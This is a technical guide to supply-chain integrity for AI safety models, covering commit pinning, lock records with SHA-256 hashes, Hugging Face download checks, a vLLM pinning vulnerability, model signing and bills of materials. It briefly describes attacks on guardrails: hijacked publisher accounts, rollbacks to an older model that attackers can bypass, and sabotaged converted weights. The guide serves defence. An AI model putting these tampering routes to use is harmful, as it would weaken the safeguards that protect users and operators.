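GitHub's lockfiles record the exact commit of every action a project uses. Developers who download safety models usually have to write such a record themselves, covering everything that can affect a verdict. They also need to check that their servers load the recorded files, because the download software does less checking than its use of hashes suggests.

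### The procedure

1. List every component. This usually means the safety model with its tokenizer and template, any adapter and base model, any Python code from a second repository, the prompt and threshold in the service's own code, and the libraries that load the model.
2. Find the full 40-character commit hash for each repository, and check that the commit is on the publisher's main branch.
3. Download those commits and record the SHA-256 hash of every file.
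4. Keep a private copy of the files on storage that the organisation controls.
5. Load the model only from that copy, with downloads from the hub turned off.
6. Recompute the hashes each time the service starts, and stop if any differs from the record.
7. Change the record only after someone has reviewed and tested the new files.

For a new download, the command "hf download" prints the folder it saved to, and the folder's name is the full commit hash, as examples in Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* show.

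Pinning the model in a service that is already running takes more care, because the newest commit on main may not be the one its operator tested. Hugging Face's *Cache-system reference* describes `scan_cache_dir`, a function that lists the hash of every revision in a machine's cache and the branches or tags that point to it. If the cache contains only one revision of the safety model, that is the one to pin. If it contains several, access times won't show which one the service used last, because revisions share files on disk.

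Many repositories contain more files than a service needs. A trial run in the command-line guide shows 26 files in the repository for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with the weights in seven formats. Downloading only the format in use gives an operator fewer files to check and prevents the loading software from switching to another format after an upgrade.

The private copy should be downloaded into an empty folder. If Hugging Face's Python library can't reach the hub when downloading into an ordinary folder, it logs a warning and returns any file already there with the right name. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download* shows that it does this even if the caller asked for a different commit. An operator who reuses last month's folder could therefore request a new commit by its full hash and get the old files.

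### Why a branch or tag is not a pin

The first three calls below can return different files tomorrow. Only the last one asks for a fixed state of the repository.

```python
# Unsafe
snapshot_download("example/safety-model")
snapshot_download("example/safety-model", revision="main")
snapshot_download("example/safety-model", revision="v1.0")

# Safe
snapshot_download("example/safety-model",
                  revision="<full 40-character commit hash>")
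```

A branch moves with every new commit, and an owner can move a tag at any time. A pull-request reference can also change, since whoever opened the pull request can add commits to it.

Shortened hashes are also best avoided. Hugging Face's library treats a string as a commit hash only if it has all 40 characters. It looks up anything shorter on the hub, as it would a branch or tag name. In ordinary Git, a branch or tag whose name matches a shortened hash takes precedence over the commit.

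Bandit, a free tool that scans Python code for common security mistakes, can find these calls automatically. Its *B615* check flags downloads from Hugging Face that specify no revision, or that specify "main", a version tag or a pull request. It covers model and tokenizer loading, datasets, single files and whole repositories. Bandit rates the problem as medium severity and classes it as downloading code without an integrity check. The check was added in version 1.8.6, so a project with unpinned models can still pass a scan by an older version.

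A clean result from B615 shows that the calls Bandit recognised specify something that looks like a commit. Bandit reads the code without running it or contacting the hub, so it can't check whether the commit is on the publisher's main branch or whether the right files were downloaded. It also doesn't detect a model name in a server's start-up command or inside another model's configuration file, and the latter matters for adapters.

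### A worked example: Aegis and its base model

NVIDIA's Aegis Defensive is an adapter for Meta's original Llama Guard, so a service that uses it needs files from two repositories. Suppose a developer pins only the adapter:

```python
base = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("meta-llama/LlamaGuard-7b")
guard = PeftModel.from_pretrained(
    base,
    "nvidia/Aegis-AI-Content-Safety-LlamaGuard-Defensive-1.0",
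    revision="<adapter commit>")
```

The adapter is now pinned, but the first line still loads whatever is on Meta's main branch. An adapter contains only adjustments to the base model, so if a layer's base weights are W and the adjustments are ΔW, the service runs W + ΔW. If Meta replaced W with new weights W′ of the same shape, the service would run W′ + ΔW without raising an error. NVIDIA trained ΔW for W, and probably nobody would have tested it with W′.

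Meta has little reason to retrain a model from 2023. An edit to the tokenizer or configuration is more plausible, and it would reach the service in the same way.

Bandit should flag the first line of this code, but developers can also write the code without naming the base model. The adapter's configuration file names it, and PEFT, Hugging Face's library for adapters, can use that name to load the base model and the adapter in one call. Someone who searched the code for unpinned downloads would then find only one repository, with a commit hash beside it, and might conclude that the guardrail was fully pinned.

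To pin both parts, the operator downloads each repository at a chosen commit into its own folder:

```
hf download meta-llama/LlamaGuard-7b \
   --revision <base commit> --local-dir /models/aegis/base

hf download nvidia/Aegis-AI-Content-Safety-LlamaGuard-Defensive-1.0 \
   --revision <adapter commit> --local-dir /models/aegis/adapter
```

Each download also creates a hidden folder, .cache/huggingface, for the library's metadata. The operator can delete it before computing the hashes. A third folder, "service", holds the prompt and the rules for acting on a verdict. Aegis users copy the prompt from the model card, so pinning the two repositories doesn't pin the prompt.

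The lock record for this guardrail might look like this. The repository names are real, everything in angle brackets is a placeholder, and the list of base-model files is an incomplete example.

```json
{
  "guardrail": "aegis-defensive",
  "approved": "<date and reviewer>",
  "review_by": "<date>",
  "sources": {
    "base": {
      "repo": "meta-llama/LlamaGuard-7b",
      "commit": "<40 characters>"
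    },
    "adapter": {
      "repo": "nvidia/Aegis-AI-Content-Safety-LlamaGuard-Defensive-1.0",
      "commit": "<40 characters>"
    }
  },
  "files": {
    "base/config.json": "<SHA-256>",
    "base/tokenizer.model": "<SHA-256>",
    "base/model-00001-of-00003.safetensors": "<SHA-256>",
    "adapter/adapter_config.json": "<SHA-256>",
    "adapter/adapter_model.safetensors": "<SHA-256>",
    "service/prompt.txt": "<SHA-256>",
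    "service/rules.json": "<SHA-256>"
  },
  "software": {
    "transformers": "<version>",
    "peft": "<version>"
  },
  "test_results": "<where to find them>",
  "previous_record": "<SHA-256 of the last approved record>"
}
```

An auditor can see where the files came from using the commits under "sources", and the service can check the files against the hashes under "files" without contacting the hub. The record is itself a file, so an evaluator can identify the whole guardrail by quoting the record's 64-character hash.

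The check at start-up takes only a few lines of Python:

```python
import hashlib, json, sys
from pathlib import Path

folder = Path("/models/aegis")
lock = json.loads(Path("/etc/guardrail/lock.json").read_text())

found = {}
for path in folder.rglob("*"):
    if path.is_file():
        with path.open("rb") as f:
            digest = hashlib.file_digest(f, "sha256")
        found[path.relative_to(folder).as_posix()] = digest.hexdigest()

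if found != lock["files"]:
    sys.exit("The guardrail's files do not match the lock record.")
```

The comparison fails if a listed file has changed or is missing, or if the folder contains an unlisted file. Extra files matter because loading software may use them. For example, a template file added to the folder can override the template in an unchanged tokenizer configuration.

The lock record should be stored where the account running the service can't write to it. Otherwise, an attacker who can change the weights can also update the record. The model folder should be read-only too, so that nobody can swap a file between the check and when the model loads.

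The original Llama Guard has 7 billion parameters, or about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. A machine that hashes 500 megabytes per second would need roughly 28 seconds to check it. That delay is modest for a server that restarts once a day but annoying for a service that constantly adds and removes machines. Such a service could check the files once, when it builds the disk image its machines start from.

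The operator also has to decide in advance what happens when the check fails. If the chatbot keeps answering without its guardrail, the check has made things worse. Operators usually keep a server out of use until its guardrail has started properly, and let other servers handle its traffic.

### What the download software checks

Git computes a commit hash from the contents of a repository, and it verifies a copy by recomputing the hashes of what it receives. Hugging Face's Python library can't make this check because it downloads files through ordinary web requests and never receives the Git records the calculation requires. It sends the commit hash to the hub as a label and relies on the hub to return the matching files.

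According to its source code, the library first requests each file's size and "ETag", an identifier based on a hash, from the hub. For a large file, the ETag is the SHA-256 hash from the pointer file. For a small one, it is Git's own hash, which uses the older SHA-1 method. The library then downloads the file and, if its size matches the expected one, saves it with the ETag as its name.

The library never computes the file's hash during this process. It names a cached weight file with a 64-character SHA-256 hash copied from the hub's reply, so the name doesn't show that anyone checked the contents, although it looks as if it does. Later versions of the code still compare only the size.

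A size check catches an interrupted download, which is by far the most common fault. It can't distinguish two files of the same length, such as a model before and after retraining. The library also doesn't check for damage after the download. If the caller requests a full commit hash and the file is already cached, the library returns the file without contacting the hub or reading the contents.

The one exception is when an ordinary folder already contains a large file but no note of where it came from. The library then hashes the file and compares the result with the hub's value to see whether it can skip downloading the file again. If the hashes differ, it downloads a new copy without hashing it.

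Large files are often downloaded through a separate program for Xet, Hugging Face's storage system. The procedure in Hugging Face's *Download Protocol* requires software to check the length of each piece it reassembles, but includes no step for checking a hash. A June 2026 draft specification for Xet recommends verifying the hashes of downloaded content "when possible" but doesn't require it. The Xet program may check more than the procedure requires, but an operator shouldn't depend on that.

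An ordinary download is still reasonable. The connection is encrypted, so a stranger on the network can't easily alter the files, and Hugging Face has every reason to serve the right ones. But a commit pin relies on the hub's systems, and any server in between, to work correctly. Some companies download through an internal mirror, which then supplies both the file and the size to compare it with.

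Client software can also corrupt a download. HfHub (2026), an unofficial client written in Elixir, had a bug of this kind. When the hub redirected a download to another address, the client saved the text of the redirect message at the start of the file, before the real contents. The bug was found when another project's download did not match the SHA-256 hashes its developers had recorded earlier. A size check would also have caught it, because the extra text made the file longer.

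A lock record should use SHA-256 hashes, because MD5 can detect accidental damage but not deliberate tampering. Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications, has a command that checks models downloaded directly from Meta. In code from 2025, the command used MD5, with a comment that this is "not for security purposes" and a reminder to switch to SHA-256.

### What "hf cache verify" adds

Hugging Face's *huggingface_hub v1.1.0* (2025), released that November, added a command for checking downloaded files, "hf cache verify". The command fetches the hub's list of files for a revision, computes the hash of each local file and checks it against the list. It works on the cache or on an ordinary folder. If a hash differs, the command names the file, prints both values and reports failure to any script that called it.

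Missing and extra files produce only a warning by default. In the code that Hugging Face proposed for the command, a folder with an unexpected template file would get the warning and then the message "All checksums match." An operator should therefore add --fail-on-missing-files and --fail-on-extra-files, which turn these warnings into errors. The operator should also specify the commit, because without one the command compares an ordinary folder with main, and a correct copy of a pinned model will fail as soon as the publisher edits a file.

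This is an improvement on the size check, but the expected hashes come from the hub at the time of the check. If a fault or an attacker changed both a file and the hub's record of its hash, the two would still match. Comparing the file with a hash that the operator stored last year would reveal the change.

The difference is largest for operators who don't pin. Someone who checks against "main" or "v1.0" learns only that their files match what the name points to today, which may not be what they tested. If they specify a full commit hash instead, the publisher can't change the expected values, and the remaining risk is a fault or intrusion at the hub or a mirror. That is much less likely but would be serious, because one compromised hub could affect thousands of services.

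| Problem | Size check during download | "hf cache verify" with a full commit hash | SHA-256 stored earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download stops early | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Wrong file of the same size arrives | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Someone alters the file on the server's disk | Missed | Detected when someone runs the command | Detected at the next start |
| Hub or mirror supplies an altered file with a matching hash | Missed | Missed | Detected |
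| Owner deletes the pinned commit | Download fails | Check can't run | Check still works |
| File was already bad when the operator recorded it | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The limit in the last row applies to any method that compares a file with an earlier copy. A stored hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the operator recorded the hash, so the first download deserves the most care. It makes sense to run "hf cache verify" before adding the new files to the lock record, because the command compares them with the hub's hashes. A second download from another network gives some protection against a faulty mirror. These checks don't measure the model's quality, which requires testing.

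### CVE-2026-47155: when vLLM ignored the pin

An operator can specify the right commit and still get files from another one if the loading software doesn't pass the commit on. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on servers, had this vulnerability (CVE-2026-47155) in every version before 0.22.0.

In vLLM, an operator can pin a model with the setting --revision and the Python code that comes with it with --code-revision. Corgea's *vLLM's Artifact Pin Decay allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code* reprints the full security advisory, which lists the places where vLLM dropped these settings:

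- **Custom code:** vLLM did not pass on the code revision when it loaded Python classes from an external repository.
- **GGUF files:** when the operator named a single GGUF file in a repository, vLLM downloaded it without a revision.
- **Kimi-K2.5:** the image processor for this model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, loaded without a revision.
- **BGE-M3:** two sets of extra weights for this text-search model had the revision set to "None".
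- **Kimi-Audio:** part of the model's weights and their configuration loaded without a revision.

In each case, a missing revision meant that the hub's default branch decided which files arrived.

The advisory treats Kimi-Audio, Moonshot's model for speech and other sound, as the strongest example. Its repository contains the main weights and a subfolder called whisper-large-v3. The subfolder holds a version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, which converts sound into numbers that the main model can use. Suppose an operator reviewed the repository in March, pinned that commit and started a new server in May. vLLM handled the request in two stages:

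1. It loaded the main weights from the March commit, as instructed.
2. It read the model's own list of additional weights, which gave the Whisper subfolder with no revision, and loaded that subfolder from main as it stood in May.

If Moonshot had updated the Whisper files in April, the server would have combined old main weights with new audio weights, while the operator's settings and logs still showed the March commit. Both sets of files came from one repository, so even an operator who had listed every repository would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

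None of the three models named in the advisory is a safety model, but the first two faults could also affect a safety model that an operator ran from a single GGUF file, or one that needed custom code from another repository. The Transformers bug that discarded the revision for processors had the same effect, so this kind of mistake isn't limited to vLLM.

The official record, MITRE's *Artifact Pin Decay in vLLM allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code* (2026), rates the severity as medium, at 6.5 out of 10. An attack could have a high impact on the system's integrity and would need no account on the victim's server. But the record also rates an attack as complex, presumably because the attacker would first have to change files in a repository that the victim uses. The score covers only attacks, but an auditor is more likely to face an ordinary edit by the publisher, which reaches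 the service just as easily.

No one has reported any exploitation of the flaw. The advisory states that it does not claim any model files were compromised, and it does not claim that vLLM ran custom code for operators who had forbidden it. CISA recorded the exploitation status as "none" on 23 June 2026, the day after MITRE published its record. There is also no evidence that any service's decisions changed, which would have required a publisher to edit one of the affected files after an operator had pinned the repository.

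The remedy is to install version 0.22.0 or later, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-47155* (2026). The upgrade corrects future downloads, and the cache can help an operator find out whether a server loaded unpinned files in the past. Hugging Face's library writes a small file for "main" in the cache when software requests that branch, but not when it requests a full commit hash. If the cache of a supposedly pinned service has an entry for main, some software requested that branch. The request could have come from an innocent earlier download or another program on the same machine, so the entry is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove the flaw had any effect.

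If a service had followed the procedure above, with a complete private copy and no access to the hub, vLLM could only have used the Whisper files in that copy or stopped with an error. This is the main argument for loading from local files instead of relying on each program to pass on a commit hash. The lock record also needs to include the vLLM version, because the same settings produced different results before and after the fix.

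### Pinning against staying current

A pinned service doesn't receive the publisher's corrections. A public correction can even make the old version more dangerous. If a publisher repairs a template that let certain attacks through, attackers can read the commit and learn exactly what the fault was. An operator who pins a model and then forgets about it may well end up with a worse guardrail than one who never pinned.

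Following main does not always deliver fixes, though. A running service keeps its model in memory and picks up a new commit only when it loads the model again, so a server that has run since spring will lack any fix published since then. Following main also misses fixes to a prompt that developers have copied from a model card, and improvements that a publisher releases as a new model.

The main drawback of pinning is that fixes arrive late, but an operator can limit the delay by reviewing changes on a schedule. With monthly reviews, fixes are delayed by about 15 days on average and a month at most. With weekly reviews, the average falls to three or four days. Urgent fixes need a faster process, in which the operator runs a short set of tests the same day and the full set afterwards.

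Each day, a script can compare the newest commit on main with the one in the lock record and alert a reviewer if they differ. It reads only the hub's list of files, so nothing new reaches the service. The reviewer then checks which files changed. If only the README changed, the guardrail can stay as it is, but the reviewer should still read the edit in case it corrects a prompt or threshold that the service copied. Any new or changed custom Python code needs to be read line by line before anyone runs it. If the template, tokenizer, configuration or weights changed, the new version needs a retest on labelled messages before the update.

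If the new version passes, the operator creates a new folder and lock record and leaves the old ones in place. One server can switch first while the others continue with the old version. If something goes wrong, the operator points the service back at the old folder and restarts it. The operator has to restore all the parts together, since nobody has tested an old adapter with a new prompt.

If an update fixed a weakness that attackers already know about, rolling back to the old version may do more damage than keeping a new one that blocks too many harmless questions. It helps to decide before updating which problems would justify a rollback and who can order one.

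The "review_by" date in the lock record guards against a forgotten pin. When the date passes, the service should alert its operator but keep running, because a missed review doesn't justify switching off a working guardrail.

All this takes staff time, and a small team may not have much. Loading main is reasonable for a prototype or a research project that needs the latest version. It's harder to defend for a guardrail whose operator makes claims about its performance, because those claims are based on tests of particular files. A team that follows main can at least log the commit hash and file hashes each time the model loads. This takes almost no effort and lets the team work out later which version was running when the guardrail gave a bad verdict.

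## Signing models and listing their components

A lock record shows that a safety model's files haven't changed since the operator recorded their hashes, but not that the files came from the publisher, because the operator could have recorded the hashes of an attacker's files. A digital signature links the files to the publisher, who signs them with a private key, a secret number that nobody else should have. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If one byte of the signed data changes, the check fails, and nobody without the private key can make a new signature that passes.

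A model often consists of a dozen files that are only usable together. The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification, from the industry group Open Source Security Foundation, defines one signature that covers them all. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes OMS as suitable for models of any size and format.

### Signing and verifying, step by step

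Suppose a publisher has a safety model in a folder called "guard". The usual software for signing it comes from Sigstore, an open-source project that lets people sign software without looking after long-lived keys. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), one command is enough:

```
model_signing sign guard --signature model.sig
```

The command works as follows:

1. It computes the hash of every file in the folder, apart from Git's own records.
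2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and hash.
3. It opens a login page, where the publisher proves who they are with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate for that identity.
4. It signs the manifest.
5. It records the signing in Sigstore's public transparency log.
6. It saves the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check them in a small separate file, model.sig.

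A user who has downloaded the folder and model.sig runs a second command:

```
model_signing verify guard --signature model.sig \
   --identity "<publisher's account>" \
   --identity_provider "<login service>"
```

The software first checks that the signature is valid, that it belongs to the identity the user typed, and that the log contains the entry. It then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

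The user has to know in advance which identity should have signed the model. Anyone with a Google account can produce a valid signature on a modified copy of Llama Guard, so the check protects a user only if it requires Meta's identity. The publisher's own website is a better place to look up that identity than the model card, because someone who has taken over the repository can edit the card to name their own account.

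Publishers can also sign with an ordinary key or a certificate from a commercial provider. This avoids the login, but these signatures don't go into Sigstore's log.

Sigstore's *Releases* describes a setting, --ignore_unsigned_files, that makes verification ignore files that are in the folder but not in the manifest. This is convenient for people who keep notes beside a model, but it needs care with safety models because verification would also succeed if someone had added a template file that changes the verdicts.

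### What a signature catches

A corrupted download is the simplest case. Verification fails because the file's hash doesn't match the one in the manifest. A SHA-256 hash stored from an earlier download would catch the same fault, but the signature also works on the first download, when the operator has no stored hash.

Signatures are most useful when someone hijacks a publisher's account on a model hub. An attacker with a stolen Hugging Face token can replace the weights but can't sign them as the publisher, so verification fails. The attacker can also delete model.sig. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, therefore argues that a missing signature must block start-up, as an invalid one does. He proposes a "warn" mode for organisations still moving to signed models, but says it provides no integrity guarantee.

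This protection depends on keeping the power to sign separate from the power to upload. Sigstore lets a GitHub Actions job sign automatically, and the signer's identity is then the job's workflow file in the publisher's repository. An attacker who can run code in that job, as the tj-actions attacker could in many projects, might get a genuine signature on a malicious model. The signature would appear in the public log, where a publisher watching for its own identity could notice an entry it didn't make. Sigstore advises signers to monitor the log this way, but publishers that don't may learn of the attack from their users.

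A silently changed model passes every check if its publisher signs it, because the signature is genuine and the files match it. But each model.sig contains the hash of every file, so an auditor with the old and new versions of model.sig can see which files changed without downloading the weights. If the publisher used Sigstore, its log also helps date the change.

Finally, an attacker who controls the storage can serve an old signed version in place of a new one, which security researchers call a rollback attack. This would help someone who knew how to get past the older safety model. The old signature remains valid because, as Kliukovkin puts it, a signature verifies "provenance, not intent". The same weakness lets an attacker substitute a different model from the same publisher. If NVIDIA had signed both Aegis Defensive and Aegis Permissive with one certificate, a check for NVIDIA's signature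 would accept either. Kliukovkin recommends checking the signer, the signed model name and, where available, the version. A lock record is stricter because it accepts only the exact files that the operator approved.

Google (2025) makes the stronger claim that, with Sigstore, any user "would get the exact same model". This needs qualifying because, as the rollback case shows, two users can receive different versions, each with a valid signature and a genuine log entry, and neither will notice unless they compare hashes.

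For an operator who already keeps a lock record, a signature matters mainly at the first download and before each update. At other times, the stored hashes detect the same changes and also detect rollbacks.

### Converted copies lose the publisher's signature

Many operators never run the files the publisher signed. To save memory, they download a GGUF copy that someone else made by rounding the weights, often to about four bits each, and the publisher's signature can't cover that copy. The converter can sign the new file, but Liu and Tsai point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) that this only establishes who made it. A dishonest converter can also put a valid signature on a sabotaged copy.

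In principle, anyone could repeat the conversion and compare the results. Liu and Tsai checked whether publishers disclose enough to do so. They examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained usable files. For up to 148 of these, the original weights and any calibration data (statistics that guide the rounding) were available. But none of the 198 recorded the build environment of the conversion program, such as the compiler and its settings. Without that record, a mismatch could result from either tampering or a difference between machines.

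The missing details turned out to be small. In one trial, the two researchers tried to reproduce a four-bit copy of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model with 335 tensors:

| What they used | Matching tensors, x86 processor | Matching tensors, Arm processor |
|---|---|---|
| Everything stated on the model card | 260 | 140 |
| The same, plus the number format of each tensor | 335 | 193 |
| The same, plus one changed compiler setting | 335 | 335 |

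The card named a standard recipe, but the person who made the copy departed from it for some tensors. The published file's header listed the formats actually used. The compiler setting controls whether the processor multiplies and adds in one step or two, which affects the rounding. Changing it had no clear effect on quality in a test with another small model. An older copy of a larger model did not match in any attempt, so the method doesn't always work.

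Liu and Tsai propose that converters sign a list of everything they used, including the hash of the original weights, so that others can repeat the conversion. Repeating it would expose a converter who altered the model, but not an attack in which someone designs the original weights to become harmful after an honest conversion.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA has gone furthest among the large publishers. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue, since March 2025. The catalogue marks them with a "Signed" badge. An undated NVIDIA security document describes signing as under way, with complete coverage as an "eventual goal". That document may well be older, but an operator should still check the badge for the exact version they use.

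A signature in NGC identifies NVIDIA as the publisher, even when another company trained the model. The example in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B labelled "bf16-tool-calling-fix". The label suggests that someone fixed the model's tool calling, in which case the files differ from Meta's original release. Verification would show that NVIDIA published this version, but not whether Meta had seen it.

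In April 2025, Google recommended Sigstore as the default way to sign models and said it planned to build signing into uploads to model hubs. Kaggle, a Google-owned site that hosts models and datasets, is an obvious candidate. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop OMS, describes Kaggle as "actively adopting" the standard. This description comes from a partner and doesn't establish which models on Kaggle have signatures.

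Hugging Face supports a different kind of signature, on commits. Git lets anyone enter any name and email address as a commit's author. According to Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG*, users can prove authorship by signing commits with a key and uploading the public half to their account, and the site then marks those commits "Verified". *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face had no stated policy on signing.

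A signed commit is much weaker evidence about a model than a signed set of files. The signature covers the whole commit record, including a fingerprint of every file in the repository, but the signer is usually vouching for only one change. For example, the file page for a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen's Qwen3Guard showed a "verified" mark beside the newest commit, but that commit was a README edit, and its author probably didn't check the model's eight gigabytes of weights first.

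Operators also can't easily check commit signatures on their own servers, because ordinary downloads leave out the Git records that contain them. An operator who copies the whole repository with Git can run the check, but needs the signer's public key. Hugging Face had no public directory of users' keys, according to a reply in the forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys*. A local check could therefore give a different result from the badge on the website.

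A publisher can add an OMS signature to a Hugging Face repository as an ordinary file, and IBM does this for its Granite language models. The *granite-4.1-8b* repository includes an 11-kilobyte model.sig that is about a month newer than the weights. IBM changed the README at about the same time. IBM's verification command doesn't exclude the README, so any edit to that page requires a new signature. A newer signature therefore doesn't show that the weights changed, but comparing the old and new manifests would show whether they did.

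### Which safety models have signatures

NVIDIA's Nemotron guards are the most likely to have signatures. NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Content Safety on Hugging Face and NGC on the same day, and its policy implies that the NGC files are signed. An operator who downloaded the Hugging Face copy could try verifying it against the NGC signature, but this will work only if the two folders contain the same files. NVIDIA's *nemotron-3.5-content-safety* lists the newer Nemotron 3.5 guard in NGC as a container, a package that includes the software for running the model. A check on the container doesn't necessarily cover model files that it downloads later.

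IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* says that Granite "language models" are signed, but it presents the Granite Guardian models separately and does not say whether they are signed too.

Llama Guard 3 probably has no signature file in its repository. PaddleNLP's *Llama-Guard-3-8B Files*, a file list from another project's copy of the model, includes none, and none of the 20 commit titles in Meta's history includes a reference to one. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a copy can leave files out, and it doesn't cover Llama Guard 4. Google distributes ShieldGemma through Kaggle and Hugging Face, according to its *ShieldGemma model card*. Google has plans for signing, but they don't establish that ShieldGemma is signed on either site. Signatures for Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are also unconfirmed.

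An operator can check any of these by looking for a file such as model.sig at the commit they intend to pin, then for a separate signature on the publisher's own site. If there is no signature, the best substitute is to compare two independent downloads.

### Keys, unused checks and false reassurance

A publisher that uses short-lived certificates doesn't have to guard a private key for years, but it still has to guard the account it signs with. It may also change its signing method. For Granite versions up to 4.2, IBM tells users to check for a Sigstore identity, Granite.Preview@ibm.com. From version 5.0, it tells them to check for a certificate issued by DigiCert instead. A script written for the old method will reject the new models. IBM calls signing "experimental" and warns of breaking changes, but an operator who has seen several false alarms may well switch the check off.

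Users who rely on certificates also need trustworthy copies of them. Under NVIDIA's instructions, users download the certificate from the same catalogue service as the model and signature, so an attacker who controlled that service could replace all three. IBM reduces this risk by publishing its certificates' fingerprints on its website, where users can compare them with what the software displays. An NVIDIA customer can get similar protection by saving the certificate once and rejecting any unexplained replacement.

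A larger problem is that most software doesn't check signatures. Hugging Face's download library doesn't even hash models during an ordinary download. Checking on the servers that run models "remains manual", according to Kliukovkin, a contributor to the widely used model-serving platform KServe. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that can verify a model before a server starts, but an operator has to install it and mark the services it should cover.

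Checking a model manually can be laborious. Under NVIDIA's procedure, the operator looks up which model version the container uses, downloads that version, the signature and the certificate, and then runs the verification. This checks only the newly downloaded copy. The container itself only compares checksums internally when it downloads its files, so the operator still has to establish that the two copies are identical.

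Computing hashes takes too little time to justify skipping the check. Kliukovkin timed the download of a 14-gigabyte model, about the size of the original Llama Guard. Hashing the files as they arrived added 0.05% to the download time, while a separate pass afterwards added 7%, or 13 seconds. He didn't time the signature check itself, but that doesn't take longer for larger models.

Someone choosing a safety model may mistake a "Signed" badge for a mark of quality, but a model that misses half of all attacks can still have a valid signature. Publishers sign after training and packaging, so the signature also covers any earlier mistakes, such as swapped labels in the configuration file. NVIDIA accurately describes a model that passes the signature check as "authentic and unaltered", but an auditor shouldn't accept this as evidence of performance.

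### Bills of materials for AI

A guardrail often has parts from several publishers. If Meta signed Llama Guard and NVIDIA signed the Aegis adapter, neither signature would show that a service uses the two together. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of all the components in a product. ralphbean explains in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that a signature helps verify where files came from and whether they have changed, a provenance record describes how somebody built the model, and a bill of materials lists what went into it. All three can use the same signed format, so an operator can sign the bill of materials too.

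The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. Sigstore's Cosign tool, which signs containers, works with both. In CycloneDX, a simplified entry for Aegis Defensive and its base model could look like this:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "bom-ref": "base",
      "name": "meta-llama/LlamaGuard-7b",
      "version": "<base commit>"
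    },
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "bom-ref": "adapter",
      "name": "nvidia/Aegis-AI-Content-Safety-LlamaGuard-Defensive-1.0",
      "version": "<adapter commit>"
    }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "adapter", "dependsOn": ["base"] }
  ]
}
```

The last part records that the adapter needs the base model. Each component can also list hashes, and the service's own prompt and rules can appear as additional files. But CycloneDX requires only a type and a name for each component. The document would still be valid without either "version" line, but it would identify the guardrail no more precisely than the sentence "we used Llama Guard" in a paper.

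SPDX version 3 has an AI section with fields for a model's version, download location and hashes. It can also record the decision threshold behind a reported test result, which matters for safety models that return a score. SPDX also labels the relationships between models. An adapter "depends on" its base, while a merged model such as Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety "descends from" Google's Gemma 3. An auditor can therefore use the label to determine whether a later change to the base repository could reach the service.

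Government guidance has moved towards identifying software components exactly. CISA's August 2025 draft of the minimum fields for software bills of materials added a hash for each component. For a safety model, the hash matters more than the version number.

The information needed to complete a bill is often missing. In the GGUF audit by Liu and Tsai, only 19 of the 198 model cards stated which release of the conversion program the publisher had used, and 18 of those came from two publishers with standard templates. None of the specifications they examined required a record tying a converted model to its calibration data. These figures describe model cards and file headers rather than formal bills, but anyone compiling a bill from published information would face the same gaps.

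A bill can also have every field filled in and still be wrong. For example, a tool that reads a service's settings may write "main" in the version field instead of a commit. Generating the bill from the lock record avoids this. The operator can then generate a new bill whenever a reviewer approves an update, and keep the old one so that an auditor can see what the guardrail contained during an earlier evaluation.

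## Testing whether a revision changed a guardrail's decisions

Finding out whether a revision changed a guardrail's decisions requires a test, because a lock record or signed manifest can show only that two revisions of the safety model differ. Readers of a published evaluation could run such a test to check whether its scores still apply to the model they download. They would first need to reproduce those scores, and some papers leave out the details this requires.

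### Scores that others can't reproduce

Meta's 2023 paper on its first safety model, *Llama Guard*, reports a score of 0.626 on ToxicChat, a set of about 10,000 examples from real conversations with chatbots. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model ranks harmful messages above harmless ones across all thresholds.

The Hugging Face user jaimebellver tried to reproduce this result and got stuck. In a thread on the model's page titled *Replicating AUPRC of 0.624 in ToxiChat* (the 0.624 is slightly off), jaimebellver asked which prompt Meta had used, how it had prepared the data, how to turn the words "safe" and "unsafe" into probabilities, and which thresholds to apply. Two other users replied that they had the same problem, and the thread contains no answer.

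AUPRC summarizes a model's performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't measure performance at the one threshold a service uses.

The question about the prompt matters more. According to *Llama Guard*, Meta replaced the model's usual six harm categories with ToxicChat's own definitions. Anyone who used the standard prompt was therefore running a different test. Meta measured the effect of such changes on a set of moderation examples from OpenAI. Using the same weights each time, the model scored 0.837 with its usual categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 when the prompt also included descriptions and a few examples.

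Researchers sometimes can't trace their own results. In *HoloAegis*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a small guardrail that compares each message with stored safe and unsafe examples. Their September 2026 revision begins with a list of corrections to the first version. They replaced a table that contained "numbers without traceable experimental records" and remeasured several baseline results because they had no record of the original runs. The first version had also used averages from different papers for other developers' safety models. The revision instead reports new tests of Google's ShieldGemma and the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard, from the research institute Ai2, on the same messages as their own system.

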